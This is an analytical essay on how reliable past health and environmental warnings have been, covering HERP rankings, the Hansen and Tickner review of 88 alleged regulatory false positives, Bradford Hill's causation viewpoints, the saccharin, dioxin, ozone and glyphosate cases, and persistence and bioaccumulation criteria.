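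Ames and Gold also deserve credit for warning about workplace exposures. Workers who handled the fumigant ethylene dibromide had a HERP of 140%, meaning they could take in more of it for their weight than the dose that gave half the rats tumours. Residues in grain scored 0.0004%. The EPA banned the fumigant because of the residues, while workplace rules still allowed the far larger exposures that Gold's group had criticised in 1981 testimony. Their later table put seven workplace chemicals at or near the top. IARC now lists four of them (formaldehyde, butadiene, acrylonitrile and trichloroethylene) as carcinogenic to humans and the other three as probably carcinogenic.

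Wildavsky's worst errors concerned the atmosphere. He doubted that the ozone layer was thinning worldwide, although a NASA-led panel had already reported losses over the northern hemisphere in 1988. His verdict on global warming was also wrong. In 2011–2020 the world was about 1.1°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century, and the UN's climate panel called the human contribution unequivocal.

On acid rain, he was right to make an exception for high-altitude forests, but he missed the largest benefit of cutting the pollution that causes it. Sulphur dioxide from power stations also forms fine particles that people breathe in. In 2005 Lauraine Chestnut and David Mills estimated that the American programme to reduce acid rain would bring benefits of about $122 billion a year by 2010, at a cost of about $3 billion. Most of the benefit came from fewer deaths due to those particles. The estimate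 depends on the money value placed on each life, but the benefits would exceed the cost even if that value were much lower.

The evidence on dioxin contradicted the sceptics about whether it causes cancer, but not clearly about how many people it harmed. In 1994, a year before Wildavsky's book appeared, the US Institute of Medicine found sufficient evidence linking the type of weedkillers in Agent Orange, which contained dioxin, to three kinds of cancer. Much of that evidence came from people who worked with the chemicals, so it is of little use for judging the risk to residents of Times Beach.

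HERP probably also understates dioxin's danger, because it compares daily doses without accounting for how long a chemical stays in the body. Half of a dose of the most toxic dioxin leaves a rat in about three weeks, but takes about seven years to leave a person. At the same daily dose per kilogram of body weight, a person therefore ends up carrying roughly 100 times as much per kilogram as a rat. Multiplying dioxin's score in the later table, 0.0007%, by 100 would raise it to about 0.07%, close to the score for caffeic acid in coffee.

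The 1987 paper's verdict on trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, has held up worst. Officials had closed 35 wells in California's Santa Clara Valley, and Ames and colleagues calculated that only two had higher scores than ordinary chlorinated tap water. The worst well contained 2,800 micrograms of trichloroethylene per litre and scored 0.004%. Ames and colleagues also believed that the solvent did not damage genes, which made it more likely that doses below some threshold were harmless. But in 2011 the EPA concluded that it causes kidney cancer partly by damaging genes, and in 2012 IARC moved it to Group 1.

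Gold later estimated a safe level of 210 micrograms per litre, far more lenient than the federal limit of 5. The worst Californian well had 13 times her level. A contaminated well in Woburn, Massachusetts, which the 1987 paper had also ranked below tap water, slightly exceeded it. Her estimate included a 1,000-fold safety margin, so these figures don't show that the water made anyone ill. State researchers in Woburn later found that children whose mothers had drunk the well water during pregnancy had about eight times the odds of leukaemia. But the study had only about 20 cases, so its result was compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one.

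## What happened when 88 alleged false alarms were re-examined?

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner studied how often precaution goes wrong. They collected 88 cases in which someone had accused the authorities of acting against a minor or imaginary risk, and accepted only four of the accusations. Most of the cases came from four works, including Wildavsky's book. Hansen and Tickner published the full list in 2013 in the European Environment Agency's second volume of case studies.

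While preparing their first volume, published in 2001, the European Environment Agency's editors had invited industry to send examples of unnecessary precaution, but received none they thought suitable. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions two candidates left for later study, the dumping of sewage sludge in the North Sea and the Y2K computer bug. R. L. Maynard, who reviewed the first volume, asked how anyone could recognise an unnecessary precaution. If a company drops a drug because of a worrying laboratory test, nobody will know whether the drug would have harmed patients.

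### How the researchers sorted the cases

The researchers searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. At least 34 of the 88 cases come from publications of the American Council on Science and Health, the advocacy group that also attacked the cranberry and Alar scares.

A case counted as a regulatory false positive if an authority had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. Bans, restrictions and warning labels counted as action, but further research did not. The researchers took "high confidence" from the UN climate panel's scale, on which it means 67 to 95%. They read the reviews of international panels, then those of national agencies, then journal articles, and judged how far these agreed, rather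 than calculating a percentage for each case. If expert bodies disagreed, the researchers usually did not count the case as a false positive.

Counting the entries in Hansen and Tickner's list gives this distribution:

| Category | Meaning | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | There was both a hazard and exposure to it | 28 | PCBs, ozone loss |
| "The jury is still out" | The hazard or exposure was uncertain, or experts disputed the evidence | 32 | Mobile phones, cyclamate |
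| Unregulated alarm | No authority acted | 11 | MMR vaccine, coffee |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics dismissed one harm and overlooked others | 7 | Hair dyes, nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Acting against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites, Alar |
| False positive | Both conditions met | 4 | Saccharin, food irradiation, swine flu, corn blight |

Some of these categories don't show whether the warning was right. A ban on nitrites might have caused botulism, for example, but that has no bearing on whether nitrites in bacon cause cancer. The categories also overlap. Hansen and Tickner put nuclear power under "too narrow a definition of risk", but note that it would also fit under unregulated alarms because the United States never formally stopped the construction of new plants.

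### The four false positives

In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that the rat tumours arose in a way that probably doesn't apply to people, and the label requirement ended in 2000.

Food irradiation uses gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams to kill insects and bacteria. The FDA allowed it for canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew permission in 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. Researchers couldn't test safety in the usual way, by giving animals a greatly exaggerated dose, because the animals refused to eat heavily irradiated food. The World Health Organization declared food irradiated at moderate doses safe in 1981, and the FDA began to allow more uses in 1983. By then there were more than 400 animal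 studies, but the agency considered only five good enough to support safety on their own. Hansen and Tickner limit their verdict to people who eat the food, because they found no similar evidence that the process is safe for workers.

The swine flu case began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill and one died. Their virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and experts believed that every new flu strain had been followed by a major epidemic. One adviser suggested making a vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Officials feared that they could not distribute it fast enough, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers. Four developed minor symptoms, and none became seriously ill.

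About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. There was one case per 100,000 to 200,000 people vaccinated, which implies roughly 200 to 400 cases, compared with less than one per million among everyone else. The epidemic never came. The federal health department spent over $100 million on the programme, and the government later paid $83 million in compensation. Hansen and Tickner argue that the decision was not obviously wrong given what was known and how many people might have died. That is a good reason to have made the vaccine, but a weaker reason to have given it to millions of people before a second outbreak had appeared anywhere.

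Southern corn leaf blight, a fungus, destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop in 1970. The Department of Agriculture expected another disaster and arranged for farmers to plant more in 1971. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because of the weather, and the harvest set a record.

Only the saccharin case is a mistaken claim that a chemical harms people. Irradiation is a process, not a chemical, and the other two cases were failed forecasts of epidemics, one in people and one in maize. In all four cases, the authorities' actions left the evidence intact. Americans kept using saccharin, researchers could keep testing irradiated food, and everyone knew within about a year whether the flu and the blight had been as bad as officials feared. A successful ban ends people's exposure and so removes this kind of evidence, which makes the second condition hardest to meet for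 the strictest regulations.

### Cox's critique of the "real risks"

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, called the attempt to count false positives an excellent idea but objected to the researchers' method. He argued that they had called many risks "real" when nobody had shown any actual or potential harm. According to Cox, their reasons included the lack of a known safe threshold, a company's contamination of its own product, and associations that they treated as causes. They had also treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Such criteria could make even an imaginary risk look real, which might explain why the researchers found so few false positives.

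The categories support part of this objection. A case counted as a false positive only if there was high confidence that there was no harm, but it counted as a real risk if there was a hazard and any exposure, however small. In 1990, for example, Perrier recalled its mineral water after chemists found traces of benzene in it. Benzene causes leukaemia and people had drunk the water, so the case counts as a real risk, even though the warning greatly overstated the danger. The FDA estimated that drinking about half a litre a day for life would raise a person's risk of cancer by only about one in a million, and the contamination had not lasted nearly that long.

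Cox also objected that the researchers had inferred a real dioxin risk from the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil. That assumption is reasonable for setting a safety limit, but it doesn't show that children were harmed in a place like Times Beach, one of the 28 real risks. Asbestos in schools and Love Canal are also among the 28, though the evidence supports some claims about each much better than others.

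Hansen and colleagues published a reply in the same issue of the journal. In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently but, having examined so many cases, remain confident that genuine false positives are few. They also say their judgments are transparent enough for others to repeat. That is only partly true of the chapter, which explains a handful of verdicts and refers readers to Hansen's 2004 master's thesis for the rest.

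Cox's objection weakens the study more than it helps the critics whose cases the study examined. Critics had presented PCBs, ozone loss, radon in houses, lung cancer from second-hand smoke and breast cancer from hormone replacement therapy as cases of excessive regulation, but all five would still count as real risks under a stricter test.

The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of precaution, objected on different grounds in an article on Cambridge Network. It complained that an alarm could not count as a false positive unless an authority had acted on it, and that "high confidence" was the authors' subjective judgment. Both points are fair, but the group was wrong to say that the authors considered the MMR question still open, because the authors had classed that scare as an unregulated alarm.

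### Entries that later evidence changed

Several verdicts look different in late 2026, and the changes favour neither side consistently.

The American Council on Science and Health included the claim that Teflon causes health problems in its list of unfounded scares for 2004, while Hansen and Tickner considered it unresolved. IARC's 2023 evaluation has since supported the warning for PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, but there is still no good evidence that the finished pans are harmful.

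For mobile phones, another unresolved entry, later evidence instead makes the alarm about brain cancer look overblown. A 2024 review by Ken Karipidis and colleagues, commissioned by the World Health Organization, found no increase in brain cancer among mobile phone users, including those who had used phones for ten years or more. However, IARC has kept radio waves in its "possibly carcinogenic" group since 2011.

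Silicone breast implants are harder to classify. In 1992 the FDA restricted them after women reported autoimmune diseases and the manufacturers failed to prove that the implants were safe. The Institute of Medicine found no convincing evidence linking implants to these diseases in 1999, and the restrictions ended in 2006. By the time of the 2007 study, the case was at least close to a false positive. In 2011, however, the FDA reported a possible link with a rare lymphoma, and later evidence confirmed it, mainly for textured implants. Some recent studies have also reopened the question of a link with certain autoimmune diseases. The label "the jury is still out" proved sensible, but largely because of a cancer that played little part in the original alarm.

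The "real risk" label for homocysteine now looks mostly wrong. Homocysteine is an amino acid in the blood, and people with more of it tend to have more heart disease. If it were an important cause, lowering it should prevent heart attacks. Robert Clarke and colleagues tested this in 2010 by combining eight randomised trials with 37,485 participants. B vitamins lowered homocysteine by about a quarter but did not reduce heart attacks over about five years. Very high levels, which occur in a rare inherited disorder, do damage blood vessels, and folic acid may prevent some strokes. But moderately raised homocysteine seems to be mostly a sign of heart disease risk rather than a cause. The entry was still labelled a real risk in 2013.

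Monosodium glutamate (MSG), a flavour enhancer, is also listed as a real risk. In 2000 Raif Geha and colleagues tested 130 people who believed they reacted to it. Only two reacted consistently to 5 grams of MSG without food but not to a placebo, and their symptoms did not recur reliably when they took it with food. European regulators are more cautious than American ones, and in 2017 set a daily limit that some people exceed. At most, the evidence supports a warning about large doses, not the popular belief that MSG in a restaurant meal makes many people ill.

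### How rare are false positives?

The figure of four in 88, or about 5%, changes considerably with the definition:

| What counts as a false alarm | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, out of all cases | 4 of 88 | 5% |
| False positives, out of false positives and real risks only | 4 of 32 | 13% |
| False positives and all unregulated alarms, out of all cases | 15 of 88 | 17% |
| The same, leaving out unresolved cases | 15 of 56 | 27% |
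| False positives, unregulated alarms and unresolved cases, out of all cases | 47 of 88 | 53% |

The last row gives only an upper limit, because it treats every unproven warning as false. Counting all the unregulated alarms as false is also too harsh, because one of them concerns the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious pelvic infections before its manufacturer stopped selling it in 1974.

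A better test is whether the harm was real, regardless of whether an authority acted. That test adds the alarms over coffee, Bendectin, MMR and homocysteine to the four false positives, along with those over cranberries and cyclamate, which Hansen and Tickner consider unresolved. The total is then ten overblown warnings, or 11% of the list. Including mobile phones, MSG and Perrier would raise the share to 15%. These counts also depend on judgment, but they suggest that clear false alarms were at least twice as common on the list as the 5% figure implies, though still a small minority.

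This is fairly strong evidence against the critics, who had picked the cases as examples of error. But the list is not a random sample of precautionary regulations, so it can't be used to estimate how often precaution goes wrong. Hansen and Tickner also write that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", but they did not count false negatives by the same method.

Hansen and colleagues' cases don't support their broad conclusion in 2007 that concern about false positives was not a reasonable argument against applying the precautionary principle in future. A more precautionary agency would act on weaker evidence than the agencies they studied. They explain the small number of false positives by suggesting that court challenges, cost-benefit requirements and fear of being accused of hysteria make agencies slow to act on uncertain risks. If so, the record mostly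 reflects agencies that waited for strong evidence. If an agency acts only on warnings that have at least a 90% chance of being right, and its estimates are accurate, no more than about one in ten of its regulations should prove unnecessary. If it starts acting on warnings with a 50% chance, up to half of the additional regulations could prove unnecessary.

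## Does a known mechanism make a warning more reliable than a statistical link?

Past warnings give conflicting evidence on whether a known mechanism is a better guide than a statistical association. An association does not show why exposed people have more disease, while mechanistic evidence often leaves open how much harm occurs at ordinary doses. The coffee scare of 1981 rested on an association alone and collapsed. The warning about the ozone layer came from chemistry, before anyone had measured a loss, and proved right. The history of benzene, however, suggests that association is the better guide.

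### How scientists judge causation

The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill helped show that smoking causes lung cancer. His 1965 paper *The Environment and Disease* lists nine things to consider before calling an association causal. The examples in the table come from cases covered earlier.

| Viewpoint | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more disease do exposed people have? | Ohio benzene workers had five times the expected leukaemia deaths |
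| Consistency | Do other researchers find the same thing elsewhere? | Several teams repeated the finding that lead lowers IQ |
| Specificity | Does the exposure go with one particular disease? | Mesothelioma is rare in people who never met asbestos |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Kidney disease may raise PFOA in the blood, not the reverse |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure mean more disease? | Asbestosis became more common with years in the job |
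| Plausibility | Is there a credible mechanism? | Lead was a known poison before companies added it to petrol |
| Coherence | Does causation fit the other known facts? | Eggshells thinned from the late 1940s, when farmers began to use DDT |
| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the outcome? | Birth defects did not fall after Bendectin left the market |
| Analogy | Has something similar done similar harm? | Thalidomide had shown that a drug taken in pregnancy can cause birth defects |

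Hill did not mean his list of nine as a checklist. He wrote that none could prove causation and none was indispensable, although it is hard to see how a cause could come after its effect. One of his closest colleagues, quoted by Lucas and McMichael in *Association or causation*, called the list an "aid to thought". Hill was especially reluctant to demand a plausible mechanism, because what seems plausible depends on the biology of the day. In 1854 John Snow found that London houses supplied by one water company had about 14 times as many cholera deaths as houses supplied by another. He was right to blame the water, decades before scientists agreed that a bacterium causes cholera.

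IARC's panels weigh mechanistic evidence alongside studies of people and animals. In 2016 Martyn Smith and colleagues gave them a standard way to sort that evidence, a list of ten "key characteristics" drawn from known human carcinogens. A carcinogen may react with DNA (or turn into something that does), damage genes, disrupt DNA repair, change how genes switch on and off, or cause oxidative stress (damage from reactive forms of oxygen). It may also cause chronic inflammation, suppress the immune system, act through hormone or other receptors, make cells immortal, or alter how cells multiply, die or get nutrients.

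The list helps panels avoid overlooking evidence, but a feature shared by most carcinogens is informative only if harmless substances usually lack it. In 2017 Richard Becker of the American Chemistry Council, an industry association, and colleagues tested this with results from automated cell tests that covered seven of the ten characteristics. The results were no better than chance at distinguishing chemicals that the EPA considered carcinogenic from those it did not, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1. Quick cell tests are the weakest kind of mechanistic evidence, though, so the study provides little evidence about the value of changes that researchers observe in exposed people. IARC requires that stronger kind of evidence before mechanism can help move a substance into Group 1.

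The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes both an association and a mechanism. Without a mechanism, a hidden third factor might explain the association. The association is needed to show that the mechanism matters, since the body may counteract it. For example, homocysteine damages blood vessels at very high levels, but lowering moderate levels did not prevent heart attacks.

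Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, objected that doctors were right to accept treatments such as aspirin long before anyone knew how they worked. Phyllis Illari replied that the thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. That reading answers the objection but makes the thesis much less demanding, since a large study that rules out chance, bias and confounding is itself evidence of a mechanism.

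The history of benzene supports Howick's view. French doctors linked it to leukaemia in 1928, and in 1977 American officials acted on deaths among workers, although researchers had tried for decades to reproduce the disease in animals and failed. In 1979 Cesare Maltoni and Carlo Scarnato reported tumours in rats fed benzene, mostly in a gland near the ear. In 1982 IARC's panel accepted that benzene causes cancer in people while still rating the animal evidence as limited. Scientists now know that the body converts benzene into products that damage bone marrow, but they still debate which of those products matter most, and more people would have died if officials had waited for that answer.

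### Saccharin and dioxin

Saccharin and dioxin both caused tumours in rodents. Mechanistic evidence led IARC to downgrade saccharin and to upgrade dioxin.

The saccharin tumours appeared in the bladders of rats, mainly males, whose feed was several per cent sodium saccharin from birth or before. Over two decades, Samuel Cohen and other researchers worked out the following explanation:

1. Large doses of the sodium salt made the rats' urine less acidic and changed its mineral content.
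2. Rat urine is concentrated and, especially in males, rich in protein. Under these conditions, calcium phosphate in the urine formed tiny crystals.
3. The crystals injured the cells lining the bladder.
4. Neighbouring cells divided to replace them, and a lifetime of extra divisions led to tumours.

Bruce Ames had proposed this kind of explanation for many high-dose animal tests, and researchers tested its steps for saccharin. When they made the rats' urine more acidic, the crystals did not form and the bladder lining stayed normal. Other sodium salts, including a form of vitamin C, had similar effects, so the effects did not depend on the sweetener itself.

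Human urine contains far less protein, and the crystals do not form in it. In 1998 Shozo Takayama and colleagues reported that 20 monkeys fed saccharin five days a week for up to 24 years had no crystals and no bladder damage. Studies of people gave similar results. In 1980 Robert Hoover and Patricia Strasser compared about 3,000 Americans who had bladder cancer with almost 5,800 who did not, and found no higher risk overall among users of artificial sweeteners. In 1999 IARC moved saccharin from Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic", to Group 3, "not classifiable".

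The mechanism explained why a sound animal test gave the wrong answer for people. By itself, it would have been weaker evidence that saccharin doesn't cause cancer in people, because saccharin might have done so in some other way. The large human study made that less likely.

In 1997, IARC's panel had only limited evidence from human studies that TCDD, the most toxic dioxin, causes cancer, and could not have called it a proven carcinogen on those studies alone. The most heavily exposed workers had about 1.4 times the expected number of cancer deaths. But the excess was spread over many kinds of cancer, which was unusual for a carcinogen and could have reflected some other difference between the workers and the general population.

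Dioxin acts by attaching to the Ah receptor, a protein that turns genes on and off. Mice bred without this receptor escape most of dioxin's toxic effects. People have the receptor too, and it works in much the same way. The IARC panel also noted that the most exposed workers had tissue levels of dioxin similar to those of rats that developed tumours. It therefore put TCDD, the most toxic dioxin, in Group 1, the category for substances that cause cancer in humans. A later panel judged the human evidence sufficient as well, though much of it came from longer follow-up of the same groups of workers.

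Humans and mice share the receptor that dioxin binds to, but the human version typically binds it more weakly than that of the most sensitive mice, so the same dose can affect the two species differently. The mechanism is good evidence that dioxin can cause cancer in people, but we cannot use it to work out how many cancers the soil at Times Beach would have caused.

### Ozone

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what became of CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs are so unreactive that nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. Molina and Rowland reasoned that the gases must drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine atoms. Each atom would then go through two reactions:

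Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule (O₃), and the second frees the chlorine atom to destroy another. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. This explained how a trace gas could thin a layer that protects people from skin cancer.

An association study could not have given this warning, because no ozone loss could yet be measured. But the predicted loss changed whenever chemists remeasured the reaction rates. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated an eventual loss of about 7%. Its estimate rose to about 16% in 1979 and fell to 2 to 4% in 1984. Someone judging the warning in 1984 might reasonably have called it overblown.

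In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. None of the models had predicted this. The second of Molina and Rowland's reactions needs free oxygen atoms, which are plentiful about 40 kilometres up but scarce at the lower altitudes where the Antarctic ozone was disappearing.

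Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed an explanation in 1986. During the polar winter, thin clouds form in the stratosphere, and chlorine compounds that are normally harmless to ozone react on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the gas into atoms, which attack ozone and form chlorine monoxide (ClO). Pairs of ClO molecules then combine, and sunlight breaks up the product and frees the chlorine, so the cycle can repeat without free oxygen atoms.

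Some scientists attributed the ozone loss to shifting winds or to nitrogen compounds produced by solar activity. In 1987, instruments on a high-flying aircraft measured a sharp rise in chlorine monoxide in the same air where ozone fell, which was strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs that September, before scientists had finished analysing the flight data.

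Molina and Rowland identified chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a threat to the ozone layer 11 years before the ozone hole was reported. Their chemistry was sound but incomplete. Scientists later measured the slower loss it predicted high in the stratosphere, but reactions it left out caused a larger loss, earlier and in a different place. A known mechanism can therefore lead scientists to underestimate a harm as well as to exaggerate it.

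### Why weak associations often fail

Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible links between a chemical and a cancer, and 50 are real. Their studies are large enough to detect half of the real links. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. In half of those chance results, the chemical will seem to protect against cancer, so 2.5% of the harmless chemicals will appear to cause it.

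| | Real links found | False links found | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One study of each link | 25 | 24 | 49% |
| Two independent studies, both positive | 12 or 13 | Fewer than 1 | About 5% |
| One study of each link, with bias | 25 | 114 | 82% |

The last row shows the results if flaws in the studies raise the false-positive rate from 2.5% to 12%. Repeating a study greatly reduces errors due to chance, but it doesn't correct a bias that both studies share. A larger study with the same bias only makes the wrong answer look more precise.

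A modest bias is enough to produce a weak association. Suppose a hidden factor doubles the risk of a disease and is present in 60% of people exposed to a chemical but only 30% of others. The exposed group will then have 1.6/1.3, or about 1.23, times the risk of the others, even if the chemical is harmless. Strong associations are harder to explain this way. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues pointed out that a hidden factor could fully explain why smokers had nine times the lung cancer of non-smokers only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could suggest such a factor.

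Paolo Boffetta and colleagues argued in 2008 that epidemiology is especially prone to false positives and that researchers tend to exaggerate new findings. In 1993, for example, Mary Wolff and colleagues compared 58 women who had breast cancer with 171 who did not, and found about four times the risk among those with the most DDE, the main breakdown product of DDT, in their blood. When Francine Laden and colleagues combined five American studies with about 1,400 patients in 2001, the association disappeared. The 1993 association was strong, but it came from few patients, and small studies tend to reach statistical significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect.

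Aaron Blair and colleagues rightly replied in 2009 that Boffetta's team had ignored false negatives, which the same weaknesses also produce. In the example above, the first round of studies misses 25 of the 50 real hazards, and requiring two positive studies raises that to 37 or 38. Grandjean, in *Science for precautionary decision‑making*, adds that readers often mistake a study with no significant result for evidence of safety, even though errors in measuring exposure may have hidden the harm.

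Blair's team also said that, to their knowledge, public health decisions never depend on a single study. That is usually true of formal reviews, but the US government offered to move hundreds of families from Love Canal within days of one small, flawed chromosome study.

### Glyphosate

In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic" (Group 2A). It found limited evidence that glyphosate causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma in people, sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals, and strong mechanistic evidence that it damages DNA and causes oxidative stress. The EPA calls glyphosate "not likely" to cause cancer, and the European Union's agencies do not classify it as a carcinogen.

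IARC judges hazard and the EPA judges risk, which explains part of their disagreement about glyphosate. It doesn't explain IARC's disagreement with the European Chemicals Agency, whose risk assessment committee, despite its name, also classified glyphosate by hazard. The committee decided in 2022 that the evidence did not justify a cancer classification, so it and IARC must disagree about the evidence.

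One reason is that IARC and regulators read different studies. IARC uses only publicly available evidence, while regulators also use unpublished tests that manufacturers commission. According to KBIA's *Supreme Court overturns $1.25 million Roundup lawsuit* (2026), the EPA said it had considered "a significantly more extensive and relevant dataset". In 2019 Charles Benbrook, who has been an expert witness for people suing Monsanto, compared the tests for genetic damage. About 70% of the published tests IARC relied on were positive, while 99% of the unpublished company tests the EPA relied on were negative. Some of this gap may reflect who paid for the tests, but many of the published tests used whole weedkillers, which contain other ingredients, or unusual methods.

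Another reason is that reviewers analyse the animal tests differently. If researchers look for 20 kinds of tumour in both sexes in 12 experiments, they make 480 comparisons, and about 12 could show a significant increase by chance. In 2020 Christopher Portier reported 37 significant increases in 13 rodent studies and concluded that glyphosate causes cancer in animals. Kenny Crump and colleagues allowed for the number of comparisons and found no more positive results than chance would produce.

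In people, the evidence that glyphosate causes cancer is a weak association of a kind that often fails to hold up. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of glyphosate exposure and risk of lymphohematopoietic cancers* (2016), which Monsanto funded, glyphosate users had 1.3 times the risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma that non-users had, with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 1.6. Most of the underlying studies asked about pesticide use after patients had fallen ill, and patients may search their memories harder than healthy people do.

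The Agricultural Health Study avoided that problem because its researchers questioned American pesticide applicators, mostly farmers, before they became ill. In 2018 Gabriella Andreotti and colleagues reported on 54,251 of them, about 45,000 of whom had used glyphosate. The heaviest users had 0.87 times the lymphoma risk of people who had never used it, with an uncertainty range of 0.64 to 1.20. Acute myeloid leukaemia, a different blood cancer, may have been more common, but there were too few cases to rule out chance. The study's main weakness was that over a third of participants did not answer the second questionnaire, so the researchers estimated their later use. Errors in such estimates usually make a real effect look smaller.

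Luoping Zhang and colleagues then combined the most heavily exposed groups from this cohort and five other studies, and in 2019 reported a 41% higher risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Balter quotes the team's phrase "a compelling link" in *Does the most widely used herbicide on the planet cause human cancer?* The phrase seems too strong, because the increase came from the older studies, not the cohort, and each study defined heavy exposure differently. If the estimate is right, though, it matters to heavy users. About 2% of Americans develop this cancer, so a 41% increase would mean roughly 8 extra cases per 1,000 heavy users.

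Newer evidence has not settled the question. In 2025 a team led by Italy's Ramazzini Institute reported leukaemia and other tumours in rats exposed to glyphosate from before birth. According to Food Safety Magazine, some of the doses were at or below levels European regulators consider safe. But on 8 September 2026 the European Chemicals Agency's committee concluded that the study "does not change" its 2022 decision. The committee has not yet published its full reasons.

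In November 2026 the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) released three papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. According to Truthout's *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer*, the papers conclude that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen" but describe the effects as generally small and inconsistent between studies. The papers reassess existing research, so they are not independent confirmation. NIEHS's *Protocol Development* states that the team planned to rate the strength of the evidence but dropped that step.

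Commentators have read the NIEHS papers in opposite ways. *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026), a campaign group's press release, treats them as support for IARC and blames the EPA for departing from its own guidelines. *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026) points out that the two human studies NIEHS rated highest found no association with lymphoma, and that the NIEHS authors could not rule out chance. The second reading is closer to the human evidence, but being unable to rule out chance does not show that chance was responsible.

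The case for safety also lost one of its best-known papers in late 2025, when a journal retracted a 2000 review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro that had concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that court documents had shown that Monsanto employees wrote the article without being named. The journal also objected in its retraction notice that the review's conclusions on cancer relied only on unpublished Monsanto studies. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, argue that the journal should reverse its decision. The retraction removes a summary of the evidence but leaves the underlying experiments in place, so it weakens the case for safety without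 showing that glyphosate causes cancer. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) reports that the EPA will not rely on the review in its new assessment.

The EPA has to produce that assessment because in 2022 a federal court threw out its earlier finding on cancer. In August, EPA (2026) promised it for late 2026, but a month later Neeley (2026) reported in *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* that it was due in early 2027. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held, 7 to 2, that people cannot sue Roundup's maker under state law for omitting a cancer warning that the EPA does not require. The decision does not help settle the science, because the justices did not decide whether a warning was needed.

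As of late November 2026, it is unresolved whether heavy use of glyphosate raises the risk of lymphoma. The claim that residues in food cause many cancers has much less support. The highest glyphosate dose in the Ramazzini study was 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. A 75-kilogram adult would have to eat 125 kilograms of oats a day to take in that much, even if all the oats contained the American legal limit of 30 milligrams per kilogram.

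## Do persistence and bioaccumulation predict that a warning will hold up?

A laboratory can usually measure how slowly a chemical breaks down, or how much of it fish absorb, in a few months, whereas researchers needed about two decades to explain why saccharin gave rats tumours. If persistence and bioaccumulation predicted harm, governments could judge many warnings before anyone fell ill or worked out how the chemical acts in the body. The histories of PCBs and PFOS suggest that they do predict harm, but benzene, which has neither property, caused leukaemia.

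### What the legal tests measure

A chemical's half-life is the time it takes for half of it to disappear. The same chemical can have very different half-lives in water, soil and the human body. Legal tests of persistence use the half-lives in water, soil and sediment.

A chemical bioaccumulates when an organism takes it in faster than it gets rid of it. The usual measure is the bioconcentration factor, the concentration in a fish divided by the concentration in the water around it. If the factor is 5,000, fish in water containing 1 microgram per litre would contain 5 milligrams per kilogram. If nobody has tested the chemical in fish, regulators can use log Kow instead. To measure it, chemists shake the chemical with water and octanol, an oily alcohol that behaves somewhat like body fat. A log Kow of 5 means the concentration is 100,000 times as high in the octanol as in the water.

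Neither number directly measures biomagnification, the rise in concentration from prey to predator. In 1967 George Woodwell and colleagues found 0.04 parts per million of DDT in the plankton of a Long Island estuary and 75 parts per million in one of its gulls.

The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty, restricts persistent organic pollutants worldwide. REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, has one class for substances that are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic, and another for substances that are very persistent and very bioaccumulative.

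| | Stockholm Convention | REACH: persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic | REACH: very persistent and very bioaccumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life in water | Over 2 months | Over 40 days (fresh) or 60 days (sea) | Over 60 days |
| Half-life in soil | Over 6 months | Over 120 days | Over 180 days |
| Half-life in sediment | Over 6 months | Over 120 days (fresh) or 180 days (sea) | Over 180 days |
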